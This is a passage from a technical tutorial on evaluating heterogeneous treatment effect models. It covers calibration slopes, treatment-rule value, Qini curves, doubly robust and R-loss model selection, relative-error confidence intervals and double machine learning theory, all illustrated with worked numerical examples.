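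A regression of a pseudo-outcome on τ̂, with baseline predictions added to reduce noise, estimates both numbers. Regressing Y on the baseline prediction, the treatment and the treatment multiplied by τ̂ is simpler, but it generally gives a different slope, even in a randomized trial.

The slope is useful because machine-learning models find patterns in noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a treatment that had no effect on anyone and trained a random forest on 500 records. The forest predicted effects that rose and fell with the covariate, but the line fitted on 500 other records was nearly flat. Replacing the forest's predictions with that line cut the typical error by 68%.

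The second measure groups the test patients by predicted effect, often into fifths, and estimates the average effect in each group. Each is an ordinary estimate of an average effect in a randomized trial, so its confidence interval is valid even if the model is wrong. If the model has learned something about how effects vary, the average effect should rise from the lowest fifth to the highest. Like τ(x), a group average can hide variation in individual effects.

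Both measures depend on how the analyst split the data, so two analysts with the same data could reach different conclusions. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure over many random splits, 250 in their application, and report the median estimate and the medians of the interval endpoints. They prove that when the interval from each split is a 95% interval, the combined interval covers its target at least 90% of the time in large samples. Under a further condition, which they could check only numerically, coverage is at least 95%.

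Their application is a trial in the Indian state of Haryana. It compared 25 villages that received a package of small incentives, text-message reminders and local "ambassadors" for vaccination with 78 villages that received none of these. The outcome was the monthly number of young children who got the measles vaccine.

Among four kinds of model, the elastic net, a form of penalized regression, did best. Its slope β₂ was 1.05 (interval 0.83 to 1.26), and the average effect was 2.8 extra vaccinations a month. In the fifth of villages with the highest predicted effects, the package added 13.2 vaccinations a month (interval 8.2 to 18.7). In the lowest fifth, it reduced them by 8.0 (interval 2.6 to 13.4). The neural network, the second-best model, gave similar estimates of 11.2 and −6.6. The villages that gained most had low vaccination rates beforehand. These differences are large, but the trial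 was small, with 25 treated villages leaving only about five per group even before any split.

### The value of a treatment rule

A hospital may care less about the size of each effect than about whom to treat. A treatment rule f assigns each patient to treatment (f(X) = 1) or no treatment (f(X) = 0) based on the patient's covariates X, for instance by treating everyone with a positive predicted effect. The value of a rule is the average outcome if everyone followed it, E[Y(f(X))].

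Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman meets causal machine learning*, estimate the value from a trial in which n₁ patients got the treatment and n₀ didn't:

(1/n₁) Σ WᵢYᵢ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n₀) Σ (1 − Wᵢ)Yᵢ(1 − f(Xᵢ)).

Only patients whose treatment agreed with the rule contribute an outcome to the sums. Because treatment was assigned at random, the estimate is unbiased for any rule, whether it came from a neural network or a doctor. Li and Imai also show that this estimate can be more precise than one from a new trial that randomly assigns patients to follow the rule or not.

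Suppose a population has four equally common types of patient. Each type averages 10 points without the drug, and the drug adds 5, 3, 1 and −1 points for types 1 to 4, so the ATE is 2. A rule that treats types 1, 2 and 3 has a value of 10 + (5 + 3 + 1)/4 = 12.25, while treating everybody has a value of 12.

A bad rule can have a high value because it treats many people. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, compare each rule with treating the same share of patients at random. Suppose one rule treats types 1, 3 and 4 and another treats only type 2. The first has the higher value, 11.25 against 10.75. But treating a random 75% of patients gives 11.5 and treating a random 25% gives 10.5, so the first rule does worse than random treatment and the second does better. When two rules treat very different shares of patients, neither the value nor the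 gain over random treatment is enough to determine which is better. Li and Imai recommend comparing them under the same budget, meaning the same maximum share of patients treated.

The estimate of a rule's value has the same weakness as Y*. Adding 100 points to every outcome should raise the estimate by exactly 100, but it does so only on average, because the patients whom the rule would treat rarely divide evenly between the arms. Li and Imai suggest first shifting the outcomes so that they average about zero.

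When the same trial has to supply both the rule and its evaluation, researchers can use the cross-fitting procedure in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*. It splits the data into parts, learns a rule on all but one, evaluates the rule on the part left out, repeats this for each part, and averages the results. Each round produces a slightly different rule, so the average describes the learning method rather than the single rule that the hospital would finally use.

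### Qini curves and rank-weighted effects

Sometimes nobody knows yet how many patients the hospital can treat, and a model has to put them in order. The test patients then provide a curve. Yadlowsky and colleagues sort them by predicted effect and define, for every share u,

TOC(u) = (average effect among the top share u) − ATE.

To estimate the targeting operator characteristic (TOC), the analyst averages the doubly robust scores of the fraction u of test patients that the model ranks highest, then subtracts the average score of all test patients. If the model ranks the four types correctly, the TOC is 3 at a quarter of patients, 2 at half, 1 at three quarters and 0 when all patients are included.

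A rank-weighted average treatment effect is a weighted average of this curve. With equal weights, it is the area under the curve (AUTOC), which is 1.82 for the four types. With weights proportional to u, it is the Qini coefficient, which is 0.625. The Qini coefficient comes from marketing, where companies use it to judge models used to choose who sees an advertisement. The Qini curve plots the total gain from treating a growing share of people. At each share, its height above the straight line for random treatment equals the gain over random treatment that Imai and Li use to evaluate a single rule.

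The Qini coefficient and AUTOC are also both weighted averages of individual effects, but with different weights. In the Qini coefficient, the weight falls linearly from +1/2 for the first person in the ranking to −1/2 for the last. In AUTOC, the weight is about 3.6 for someone 1% of the way down the ranking and falls to −1 at the end, so the first few people dominate the average.

Yadlowsky and colleagues compared the Qini coefficient and AUTOC in simulated trials of 400 people with a perfect ranking and an average effect of 1. The Qini coefficient tended to give the stronger signal when the effect was spread over half the population or more, while AUTOC did better when only a tenth of people benefited. The choice between them therefore depends on a guess about how concentrated the benefits are. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) found that different ranking measures often pick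 different models as best.

A rank-weighted effect of zero means either that the treatment effect doesn't vary or that the model's ranking is unrelated to how it varies. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence of varying effects in SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, two trials of blood-pressure treatment, but they found robust evidence for some of the advertising campaigns in a large marketing trial.

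Since only the order of the patients counts, these measures can also evaluate scores that don't estimate an effect, such as a patient's risk. Doctors often treat the patients at highest risk first, on the theory that they have the most to gain. Yadlowsky and colleagues present this broader use of the measures as an advantage, because it allows risk scores and effect models to be compared directly. But it also means that a high Qini coefficient is not evidence that a model's predicted effects are accurate.

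### Right order, wrong size

The table gives four models' predictions for the four types of patient, along with the results that a very large trial would show.

| Model | Predicted effects, types 1 to 4 | Mean squared error against τ(x) | β₂ | Value of treating if predicted effect is positive | Qini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 12.25 | 0.625 |
| Tenfold | 50, 30, 10, −10 | 729 | 0.1 | 12.25 | 0.625 |
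| Shifted | 15, 13, 11, 9 | 100 | 1 | 12 | 0.625 |
| Flat | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | undefined | 12 | 0 |

The tenfold model has the same Qini coefficient as the exact one and leads to the same treatment decisions, although it predicts a gain of 50 points for type 1 patients, who will gain 5. The average effects in sorted groups are also identical for the exact, tenfold and shifted models, so they distinguish these models only if the analyst compares them with the average prediction in each group. The flat model can't rank patients, but its squared error is far lower than that of the tenfold and shifted models, so an analyst who compared the models using Y* or Γ would choose it over both.

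Chernozhukov and colleagues choose between models with a goodness-of-fit measure, β₂² Var(τ̂(X)), that also misses errors of scale and shift. It equals the squared correlation between τ̂(X) and τ(X) multiplied by the variance of τ(X). That variance is the same for every model, so only the correlation affects the comparison, and the measure is 5 for the exact, tenfold and shifted models. The slope β₂ reveals the tenfold model's error, but it is 1 for the shifted model. To find the shifted model's error, the analyst has to compare its average prediction, 12, with the estimated ATE of 2.

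Imai and Li's area under the prescriptive effect curve is sensitive to some errors in the size of predicted effects. It resembles the Qini coefficient but assumes that patients whose predicted effect is below a chosen threshold go untreated. With a threshold of zero, it is 0.656 for the exact and tenfold models and 0.625 for the shifted model, whose predictions lead to treating type 4 patients even though the drug harms them.

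How much errors in effect size matter depends on the decision. If the hospital has doses for a quarter of its patients, it would give them to type 1 whether it used the exact, tenfold or shifted model. If the drug has side effects as bad as losing 2 points, only types 1 and 2 should take it, but a hospital using the tenfold model would also give it to type 3, who gain only 1 point.

These errors are easier to correct than a wrong order. The best linear predictor is 2 + 0.1 × (prediction − 20) for the tenfold model and 2 + (prediction − 12) for the shifted model. Both formulas give 5, 3, 1 and −1. In a real trial, β₁ and β₂ are estimates with margins of error. An analyst who has used the test patients to correct a model needs new patients to score the corrected version.

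## Scoring effect estimates when treatment was not randomized

An analyst with observational data has to estimate the propensity score, and usually the mean outcomes μ1(x) and μ0(x), before scoring any model. Errors in these estimates carry over into the score. Statisticians have proposed several substitute scores, which differ in how much these errors distort comparisons between models. All of them assume unconfoundedness and overlap.

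### A wrong propensity score

In the earlier example, every patient scores 10 without a drug and 12 with it. Model A correctly predicts an effect of 2 and model B predicts 5. Suppose half the patients take the drug, as before, but the analyst's propensity model estimates the probability at 0.4. The transformed outcome is then 12/0.4 = 30 for a treated patient and −10/0.6 = −16.67 for an untreated one. It averages 6.67, although the effect is 2. Since 6.67 is closer to 5 than to 2, model B has the lower loss, 547 against 566.

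In a trial, a larger test set averages out the noise in the comparison, but here it would only make the analyst more certain to choose B. The bias also depends on the level of the outcomes. If every score were 100 points higher, the transformed outcome would average 48.3, even though the effect would still be 2.

Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects*, ran the same simulations with random and with nonrandom treatment, estimating the propensity score each time. In a simulation where the treatment had no effect on anybody, the model selected using the transformed outcome had an average mean squared error of 0.056 when treatment was random, compared with 0.102 for a model picked blindly. When treatment was nonrandom, its average error was 1.05, compared with 0.40 for a blind pick.

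### Double robustness

The doubly robust score Γ is less sensitive to this mistake. When both outcome models are correct, its correction for their errors is zero, so dividing by the wrong propensity has no effect. Γ is still 2 for every patient, and model A's score is better by 9.

If the model for treated outcomes is also wrong and predicts 11 instead of 12, Γ becomes 11 − 10 + (12 − 11)/0.4 = 3.5 for treated patients and 1 for untreated ones, an average of 2.25. Model A still scores better, but its margin falls from 9 to 7.5.

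The general result takes a few lines to prove. Among patients with covariates x, a share e are treated, and by unconfoundedness their mean outcome is μ1. The correction for treated patients therefore averages e(μ1 − μ̂1)/ê, where hats mark estimates. The correction for untreated patients averages (1 − e)(μ0 − μ̂0)/(1 − ê). Putting both into the formula for Γ and subtracting the true effect, μ1 − μ0, leaves

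bias of Γ = (ê − e) × [(μ̂1 − μ1)/ê + (μ̂0 − μ0)/(1 − ê)].

The bias is zero if either the propensity score is right or both outcome models are right. In the example, the bias is −0.1 × (−1/0.4) = 0.25. The transformed outcome is Γ with both outcome models predicting zero, and its bias is −0.1 × (−12/0.4 − 10/0.6) = 4.67.

The bias is a product of two errors, so it shrinks quickly when both estimates improve. Halving both errors, with a propensity of 0.45 and a prediction of 11.5, reduces the bias from 0.25 to 0.06. Dividing by ê can still make the bias large where overlap is thin. If a patient's true chance of treatment is 2% and the estimate is 1%, a treated-outcome prediction that is one point too low biases Γ by one point.

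Saito and Yasui (2019), in *Counterfactual Cross-Validation*, proposed choosing models by the doubly robust loss, their average squared distance from Γ, and worked out what can put the candidates in the wrong order. Besides a candidate's true error and the scatter that all candidates share, its measured loss contains the term

−(2/n) Σ (τ̂(Xᵢ) − τ(Xᵢ))(Γᵢ − τ(Xᵢ)).

The term averages zero when Γ is unbiased, and its spread depends on how widely Γ scatters around τ(x). A good pseudo-outcome therefore has little bias and little scatter.

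### Matching, plug-in estimates and the R-loss

Other scores replace the missing effect in different ways. Craig Rolling and Yuhong Yang proposed using matched pairs in 2014. If patient j is the closest match for test patient i among those who had the opposite treatment, the stand-in for the effect is

τ̃ᵢ = (2Wᵢ − 1)(Yᵢ − Yⱼ),

and the score is the average of (τ̂(Xᵢ) − τ̃ᵢ)². It needs no propensity model.

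When sicker patients are more likely to get the drug, however, the treated patient in each pair tends to be the sicker one. Suppose each extra point of severity lowers a patient's outcome by one point, and the treated patient in each pair is one point sicker than the untreated one. Every pair then gives an effect of 1 when the true effect is 2. According to Schuler and colleagues, Rolling and Yang proved that a simplified version of their method selects the best model as the number of patients grows without limit. But close matches become hard to find when there are many covariates.

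A plug-in score uses the test data to fit a new estimate of the effect, τ̃(x), and measures each candidate's distance from it:

(1/n) Σ (τ̃(Xᵢ) − τ̂(Xᵢ))².

The new estimate can come from any method. An S-learner fits a single outcome model that takes the treatment as one of its inputs, while a T-learner fits separate models for treated and untreated patients. Both estimate the effect as the predicted outcome with treatment minus the predicted outcome without it. Suppose a T-learner in the example predicts 15 for treated patients and 10 for untreated ones. Its estimated effect is 5, so model B gets a perfect score of 0 and model A gets 9. The score does not correct the T-learner's error, whereas Γ with the same outcome models and the right propensity still averages 2, the true effect.

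The R-loss comes from a method for fitting effect models that Xinkun Nie and Stefan Wager developed, and Schuler and colleagues used it to choose between models. It needs the propensity score and m(x), the mean outcome of all patients with covariates x, treated or not. Treated patients score (1 − e)τ above m on average and untreated ones score eτ below it. In both cases, the average of Y − m is (W − e)τ. The loss measures how far a candidate is from satisfying this relation:

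(1/n) Σ [(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) τ̂(Xᵢ)]².

With the correct m and e, the expected loss is the average of e(x)(1 − e(x))(τ(x) − τ̂(x))², plus a scatter term that is the same for every candidate. In the example, m is 11 and e is 0.5. A treated patient's outcome is 1 point above m. Model A predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its loss is 0. Model B predicts 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is off by 1.5. Untreated patients give the same errors with the opposite sign, so B's loss is 2.25, which equals its squared effect error of 9 times a weight of 0.25.

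The R-loss weight is 0.25 for patients with an even chance of treatment, but only about 0.01 for patients with a 1% chance. Since the R-loss never divides by a small probability, thin overlap doesn't make it noisy. But its ranking of models can differ from the ranking by unweighted error. Suppose half the patients have a 50% chance of treatment and half have a 5% chance. Model A is off by 1 point in the first half and exact in the second, while model B is exact in the first half and off by 2 points in the second. Model B has the lower expected R-loss (0.095 against 0.125) but the higher mean squared error (2 against 0.5).

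The R-loss also depends more heavily on the propensity score than the doubly robust loss does. If the analyst sets m to 10 but uses the correct propensity, the constant prediction with the lowest R-loss is still 2. With the correct m and an incorrect propensity of 0.4, it is 1.92, and more data does not correct the error. Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation*, point out the same weakness in models fitted by minimizing this loss.

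### Judging an estimator with another estimator

A plug-in score is reliable only if it uses a good estimate of τ(x), but an analyst who already had one wouldn't need to compare candidates. Curth and van der Schaar note that choosing the plug-in estimate therefore raises the original problem of choosing among estimates again.

They also warn of "congeniality bias", a term borrowed from psychology for people's preference for information that agrees with their beliefs. A plug-in score may favor candidates built the same way as the plug-in estimate, even if the analyst fits the two on separate data. For example, suppose a drug adds 0 points for young patients, 0 for middle-aged ones and 3 for old ones, and the groups are equally common. A linear candidate predicts −0.5, 1 and 2.5, the straight line that fits these effects best. A tree-based candidate predicts 0, 0 and 2. Their true mean squared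 errors are 0.5 and 0.33, so the tree-based one is better. If the analyst plugs in another linear model, fitted on plenty of new data, that model will also predict −0.5, 1 and 2.5. The linear candidate then scores 0 and the tree-based one scores 0.5.

Scores based on Γ avoid part of this problem. They compare candidates with the pseudo-outcomes without first smoothing the pseudo-outcomes into a line, so the averages in the example would be 0, 0 and 3 if either the propensity model or the outcome models were right. The nuisance functions are also easier to check than an effect estimate, because the records include each patient's treatment and outcome. The analyst can choose between propensity models, or between outcome models, by their prediction error on held-out records. Low prediction error doesn't guarantee an accurate effect estimate, but Γ corrects the outcome models' errors to the extent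 that the propensity score is right.

Curth and van der Schaar tested for congeniality bias by counting which kind of candidate a score selected when it failed to select the best one. Plug-in scores often selected candidates of their own kind, especially when the plug-in was an S-learner. The bias was weaker for scores based on pseudo-outcomes. Scores computed with linear regression also mostly selected linear candidates, and scores computed with boosted trees mostly selected tree-based ones. However, pseudo-outcome scores with linear nuisance models selected tree-based candidates more often.

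### Which scores select good models

Since nobody can observe the true effects in real records, researchers compare the scores on simulated outcomes. Schuler and colleagues ran 16 simulations with 100 repetitions each, using 1,000 records per repetition to fit the candidates, 1,000 to score them and 1,000 to measure the true error of the selected model. They concluded that the R-loss selected good models most consistently. The models it selected had the lowest error, or tied for it, in six of the eight simulations with random treatment but only three of the eight with nonrandom treatment. In one of the other nonrandom simulations, the R-loss selected models with a mean squared error of 1.99, while simple prediction error on recorded outcomes selected models with an error of 0.02. The study didn't include the squared distance from Γ. Scores based on the value of the resulting treatment rule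 did poorly, even when Schuler and colleagues judged the selected models by that value.

To find out when each score works, Curth and van der Schaar combined real covariates with simulated treatments and outcomes. They varied, one at a time, how complicated the effect was, whether treatment depended on the covariates, and whether the linear models could fit the data. They used each score to choose among ten candidates, with 500 records. Plug-in scores did worst overall, and the R-loss and the doubly robust loss did best. Their advantage over ordinary prediction error was largest when treatment was nonrandom and the effect was simple. When treatment was nonrandom and the effect was complicated, prediction error did better, perhaps because the estimated nuisance functions added more noise than information. Reweighting the prediction error by the propensity score made no difference.

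Mahajan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 34 scores, 415 candidates and 78 datasets. Seventy-five of the datasets came from the ACIC 2016 competition, which combined real covariates with simulated treatments and outcomes. The other three used generative models fitted to real data, two on job training (LaLonde CPS and LaLonde PSID) and one on births of twins. For each score, an automated search chose and tuned the nuisance models. The table shows how much higher the selected model's mean squared error was than the best candidate's.

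| Score | ACIC 2016 | LaLonde CPS | LaLonde PSID | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed outcome | 321% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| Matching | 360% | 23% | 50% | 38% |
| Plug-in, S-learner | 95% | 90% | 74% | 29% |
| Plug-in, T-learner | 56% | 16% | 42% | 31% |
| Doubly robust loss, separate outcome models | 56% | 16% | 41% | 32% |
| R-loss | 400% | 83% | 67% | 60% |

The doubly robust loss and the T-learner plug-in both did well everywhere. The plug-in result contradicts the earlier study by Curth and van der Schaar. Mahajan and colleagues think earlier plug-in scores performed badly because researchers had tuned their nuisance models over only a few options. The R-loss, which did best in the 2018 study, was among the weakest scores. Its weighting can't explain the reversal, because all three studies judged the selected models by unweighted error.

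The study also found that selecting in two steps can improve selection with little extra work. The analyst first picks the best candidate of each type with a score suited to that type, such as the T-learner plug-in for T-learners, and then compares only these winners. This gave lower error in about 29% of cases and was never significantly worse. On the competition data, it cut the excess error of models selected by a doubly robust estimate of treatment value from 1,302% to 64%, but it barely changed the excess error of models selected by the R-loss.

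Even the best scores can select a model much less accurate than the best candidate. On the competition data, a model selected by the doubly robust loss had a mean squared error 56% above the best candidate's. In *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023) found a similar gap on four benchmark datasets. Nearly every type of estimator matched the best published results when they selected settings using the true effects, but performance was significantly worse when they used the available scores. They conclude that the choice of score and settings matters more than the choice of estimator.

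### Measuring the difference between two models

None of these studies' scores includes a margin of error, so an analyst who selects the lowest one can't tell a real difference from noise. One possible remedy is to estimate each model's error with a confidence interval. In 2019, Ahmed Alaa and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed starting from a plug-in score and removing its bias with an influence function, which describes how a quantity responds to small changes in the distribution of the data. Gao (2024), in *Trustworthy assessment of heterogeneous treatment effect estimator via analysis of relative error*, derived a more precise version,

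(1/n) Σ {(τ̃ − τ̂)² + 2(τ̃ − τ̂)[W(Y − μ̂1)/ê − (1 − W)(Y − μ̂0)/(1 − ê)]},

where τ̃ = μ̂1 − μ̂0 and every term refers to patient i. The first part is the plug-in score, and the second corrects it using the errors of the outcome models. Unlike the doubly robust loss, this formula estimates a model's own error without the added scatter.

Suppose the propensity score is correctly 0.5 in the running example, but the model for treated outcomes predicts 11 instead of 12. Models A and B then have plug-in scores of 1 and 16, corrected estimates of −1 and 8, and true errors of 0 and 9. The corrected estimate for A is negative, which a squared error can't be. When the propensity score is correct, each corrected estimate is too low by (τ̃ − τ)², the squared error of the effect that the outcome models imply, which is 1 here. Both estimates are too low by the same amount, so the difference between them,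 9, is exactly right.

Gao therefore recommends estimating the difference between two models' errors, which he calls the relative error, instead of the absolute error of each. Patient i contributes

dᵢ = (Γᵢ − τ̂₁(Xᵢ))² − (Γᵢ − τ̂₂(Xᵢ))²,

the difference between the two doubly robust losses. The estimate is the mean of the dᵢ, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 × s/√n to either side, where s is their standard deviation. If the whole interval is above zero, the second model is better. If it contains zero, the data don't settle the question.

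Estimating the relative error also makes the comparison more precise when two models are similar. Suppose outcomes in the example vary around their means with a standard deviation of 3, the nuisance functions are correct, and there are 400 test patients. Model B predicts 5 and model C predicts 5.5, so their true errors are 9 and 12.25. The typical interval for the absolute error runs from 5.5 to 12.5 for B and from 8.1 to 16.4 for C, and the overlap leaves the analyst unable to choose. The interval for the relative error runs from 2.7 to 3.8, which clearly favours B. It is narrower because most of the noise affects both models in the same way and cancels. Gao proves that its width is proportional to the root mean square difference between the two models' predictions.

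The interval is valid in large samples under several conditions:

- Outcomes are bounded, and every patient's propensity score stays away from 0 and 1 by some fixed margin.
- The estimated nuisance functions approach the true ones as the data grow, and the product of the propensity error and the outcome error shrinks faster than 1/√n. A slow outcome model is therefore acceptable if the propensity model improves quickly enough.
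- The two models don't make identical predictions, which the analyst can easily check.

Intervals for absolute error have stricter requirements. The error in each nuisance estimate must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so multiplying the number of patients by 16 must more than halve it. The intervals can also fail if the model being scored is exactly right.

Gao tested both kinds of interval on data from the ACIC 2016 competition, using 2,802 records to fit two models and 2,000 to compare them. The 90% intervals for relative error had close to 90% coverage with the true nuisance functions, linear estimates of them, and deliberately underfitted boosted trees. The intervals for absolute error also had close to 90% coverage with the true nuisance functions, but they almost never contained the true error with the underfitted trees.

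### Wrong outcome models and many candidates

The analyst fits the outcome model for treated patients on those patients alone but applies it to everybody. If treated and untreated patients differ a lot, the model has to extrapolate and may not converge to the truth, which would violate Gao's conditions. In *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) changed how the analyst fits the nuisance functions so that the interval remains valid when the outcome models are wrong, provided the propensity model is right. They add a penalty that pushes the propensity model towards balance, meaning that treated patients weighted by 1/ê, and untreated patients weighted by 1/(1 − ê), each resemble the whole sample in the features that matter for the comparison.

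On the infant home visits benchmark, the method's 90% intervals contained the true relative error in 96% of repetitions, and the method identified the better model in 80%. On the twin births benchmark, both figures were 94%. These results are for the best setting of the penalty. With other settings, coverage on the twins data fell as low as 80%. Analysts can't observe coverage in real records, so it is hard for them to know which setting to use.

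Gao's interval compares two models, but an analyst may have dozens, and testing many pairs raises the chance that the best model loses a comparison by accident. *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (Guo and Gao, 2026) therefore gives a method for building a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability. For each candidate, the method averages its relative errors against all the others, giving more weight to the strongest rivals, and drops the candidate if the average is significantly above zero. Bad candidates get almost no weight, so adding them doesn't make it harder to exclude a close runner-up. The method estimates the nuisance functions on one half of the data and the relative errors on the other, then swaps the halves. It learns the weights separately within each half, because the method dropped the best model too often when Guo and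 Gao skipped this separation.

They tested it with seven very similar random-forest models on three benchmarks, allowing a 10% chance of excluding the best model. The set excluded the best model between 2% and 4% of the time, and on average it included fewer than one inferior model. The theory requires that no two candidates differ by the same amount for every patient, so it does not cover the comparison between models A and B in the running example.

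### A procedure for observational records

These results suggest the following steps for an analyst who has to choose between effect models.

1. Fit the candidates on one part of the records and keep the rest for comparison. Include a flat model that predicts the estimated ATE for everyone. If no other candidate is significantly better than the flat model, the records don't show that any of them has captured variation in the effect.
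2. On the comparison records, estimate e, μ1 and μ0 with cross-fitting, using separate outcome models for treated and untreated patients. Tune each one for prediction, because poorly tuned nuisance models may explain much of the disagreement between the selection studies.
3. Look at the estimated propensity scores. If many are close to 0 or 1, restrict the comparison to patients who could plausibly have had either treatment, and limit the conclusion to them.
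4. Compute Γ for each patient and the relative error, with its interval, for the pairs of interest. With a long list of candidates, first select the best of each type on separate records, or use Guo and Gao's method. Report a tie when the interval contains zero.
5. Repeat the comparison with a different kind of nuisance model, such as boosted trees in place of linear regression. If the winner changes, congeniality bias or errors in the nuisance functions may have decided the result.
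6. Compare the winner's average prediction with the average Γ in groups sorted by predicted effect, as in a trial. Relative error shows only which model is closer to τ(x), and all the candidates may be far from it.

### The assumption behind every score

The procedure can't detect an unrecorded variable that influenced both treatment and outcome. In the three worlds described earlier, half the patients took a drug, and 60% of those patients recovered, compared with 40% of the rest. The analyst has no covariates, so in every world the estimates are ê = 0.5, μ̂1 = 0.6 and μ̂0 = 0.4, which match the records exactly. Γ therefore averages 0.2 in all three.

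A model that predicts an effect of 0.2 then beats a model that predicts 0 by a relative error of 0.04. This is correct in World A. In World B, where the drug does nothing, the model that predicts 0 is actually better by 0.04, and more records would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Comparing different scores would not reveal the error, because with enough records, matched pairs also average 0.2, the plug-in estimate is 0.2, and the R-loss is lowest at 0.2. All of these results are the same in World C, where the drug lowers the recovery rate by 0.1.

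## What large-sample theory guarantees in place of a test score

Relative error and the other substitute scores compare models of τ(x), so they don't help a hospital that wants the ATE, which appears in no patient's record. Statisticians instead study the procedure that produced the estimate. They imagine repeating the whole analysis many times, each time on n new patients drawn from the same population. Large-sample theory, or asymptotic theory, describes how the resulting estimates scatter around the true value as n grows. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, write that this theory "plays a much more important role" for causal effects than for prediction.

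Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, separates two worries about a causal estimate. One is that a new sample of the same size might give a very different answer, and theorems about the procedure address that. The other is that an assumption such as unconfoundedness might be false, in which case even infinite data would give the wrong answer.

### Properties of a procedure

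Suppose a large population has the same mix of patients as the original six, and the doctor makes a separate random draw for each patient, with a 1/3 chance of treatment for mild cases and 2/3 for severe ones. The ATE, written θ here, is 2.

A procedure is consistent if, for any fixed distance, the probability that its estimate falls within that distance of the truth approaches 1 as n grows. Inverse-probability weighting and the average of the doubly robust scores Γ are both consistent, but the difference of group means is not, because it converges to −1.67 instead of the true effect.

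A procedure is asymptotically normal if its estimates in large samples follow a bell curve centred on θ, with a standard deviation of σ/√n for some fixed σ. For the average of Γ with correct nuisance functions,

σ² = E[Var(Y(1) | X)/e(X) + Var(Y(0) | X)/(1 − e(X)) + (τ(X) − θ)²].

Mild patients' scores have a variance of 2/3 with the drug and without it, so their three terms are 2, 1 and 1. Severe patients' scores have a variance of 2 with the drug and 2/3 without it, so their terms are 3, 2 and 1. The sums are 4 and 6, and σ² is their average, 5. The standard error is √(5/n), which is 0.1 with 500 patients and 0.05 with 2,000.

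An estimator is efficient if it has the smallest σ that any well-behaved procedure could have without further assumptions about the population. Jinyong Hahn derived this minimum for the ATE in 1998, and the formula above attains it. Inverse-probability weighting with the true treatment probabilities is also consistent and asymptotically normal, but its σ² in this population is about 788. The hospital would need about 158 times as many patients for the same precision, because the weights multiply whole scores of 17 or 18 points instead of their much smaller deviations from the mean.

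A 95% confidence interval is asymptotically valid if its coverage approaches 95% as n grows. For a consistent and asymptotically normal estimator, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The same kind of interval can be computed for the difference of group means, but its coverage of the true effect falls towards zero as the number of patients grows, because the interval narrows around −1.67 instead of the true effect.

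### Double machine learning

The calculation of σ² used the true nuisance functions, but an analyst with observational data has to estimate them. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed a general method for estimating a single number, such as the ATE, when flexible machine-learning models supply the nuisance functions. Double machine learning is named for its two prediction tasks, one for treatment and one for outcomes. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, apply the method to the ATE. The analyst computes every patient's doubly robust score with cross-fitting, say in five parts, and averages the n scores to get θ̂. The standard error for the interval is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n.

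To see why the interval is valid, take one of the five parts, with m patients. Let Γ̂ be a patient's score with the fitted nuisance models and Γ the score with the true ones, which nobody can compute. Let B be the average of Γ̂ − Γ over the whole population, with the fitted models held fixed. Then the error of this part's average is

mean(Γ̂ᵢ) − θ = [mean(Γᵢ) − θ] + [mean(Γ̂ᵢ − Γᵢ) − B] + B.

The equation always holds, because everything added on the right cancels. It splits the error into sampling noise, an overfitting term and a bias.

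The sampling noise, mean(Γᵢ) − θ, would remain even if the analyst knew the nuisance functions. The scores Γᵢ are independent and each have expected value θ, so by the central limit theorem their mean follows a bell curve centered on θ with standard deviation σ/√m.

Cross-fitting controls the overfitting term, mean(Γ̂ᵢ − Γᵢ) − B. The models were fitted on other patients, so they are fixed functions for the m patients in this part. The differences Γ̂ᵢ − Γᵢ are therefore independent draws with mean B, and the overfitting term has mean zero. Its standard deviation is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. As the fitted models approach the true functions, s goes to zero, and the term becomes negligible compared with the sampling noise.

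The bias B is the population average of the bias of Γ derived earlier, which multiplies the propensity error by the outcome models' errors, divided by ê and 1 − ê. Suppose ê always lies between ε and 1 − ε, so that dividing by ê or 1 − ê multiplies an error by at most 1/ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. Therefore

|B| ≤ (2/ε) × (root mean square error of ê) × (root mean square error of the worse outcome model).

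Only better nuisance models can reduce B, not scoring more patients with the same models, so the argument needs a condition on how fast the models improve.

When B is negligible, the errors of the five parts are essentially sampling noise from five separate sets of patients. Their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, the same as if the analyst had known the nuisance functions. Under the 2017 paper's theorem, the estimate is then consistent, asymptotically normal and efficient, and its interval is valid. The result also holds uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between the actual coverage and 95%, over all populations that satisfy the theorem's conditions, shrinks to zero as n grows.

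### How fast the nuisance errors must shrink

Sampling noise shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the bias must shrink faster than that to become negligible relative to the noise. With overlap, it does whenever the product of the two nuisance errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2).

With 10,000 patients, n^(−1/2) is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1. Two errors of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, which is the borderline. It is therefore enough for each error to shrink a little faster than n^(−1/4), even though both are far larger than the error the analyst will accept in the ATE. A smaller error in one model can also offset a larger error in the other. If the propensity error shrinks like n^(−0.4), the outcome error can shrink as slowly as n^(−0.15), because their product then shrinks like n^(−0.55), which is faster than n^(−1/2). In a randomized trial the propensity error is zero, so B is zero no matter how slowly the outcome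 models improve.

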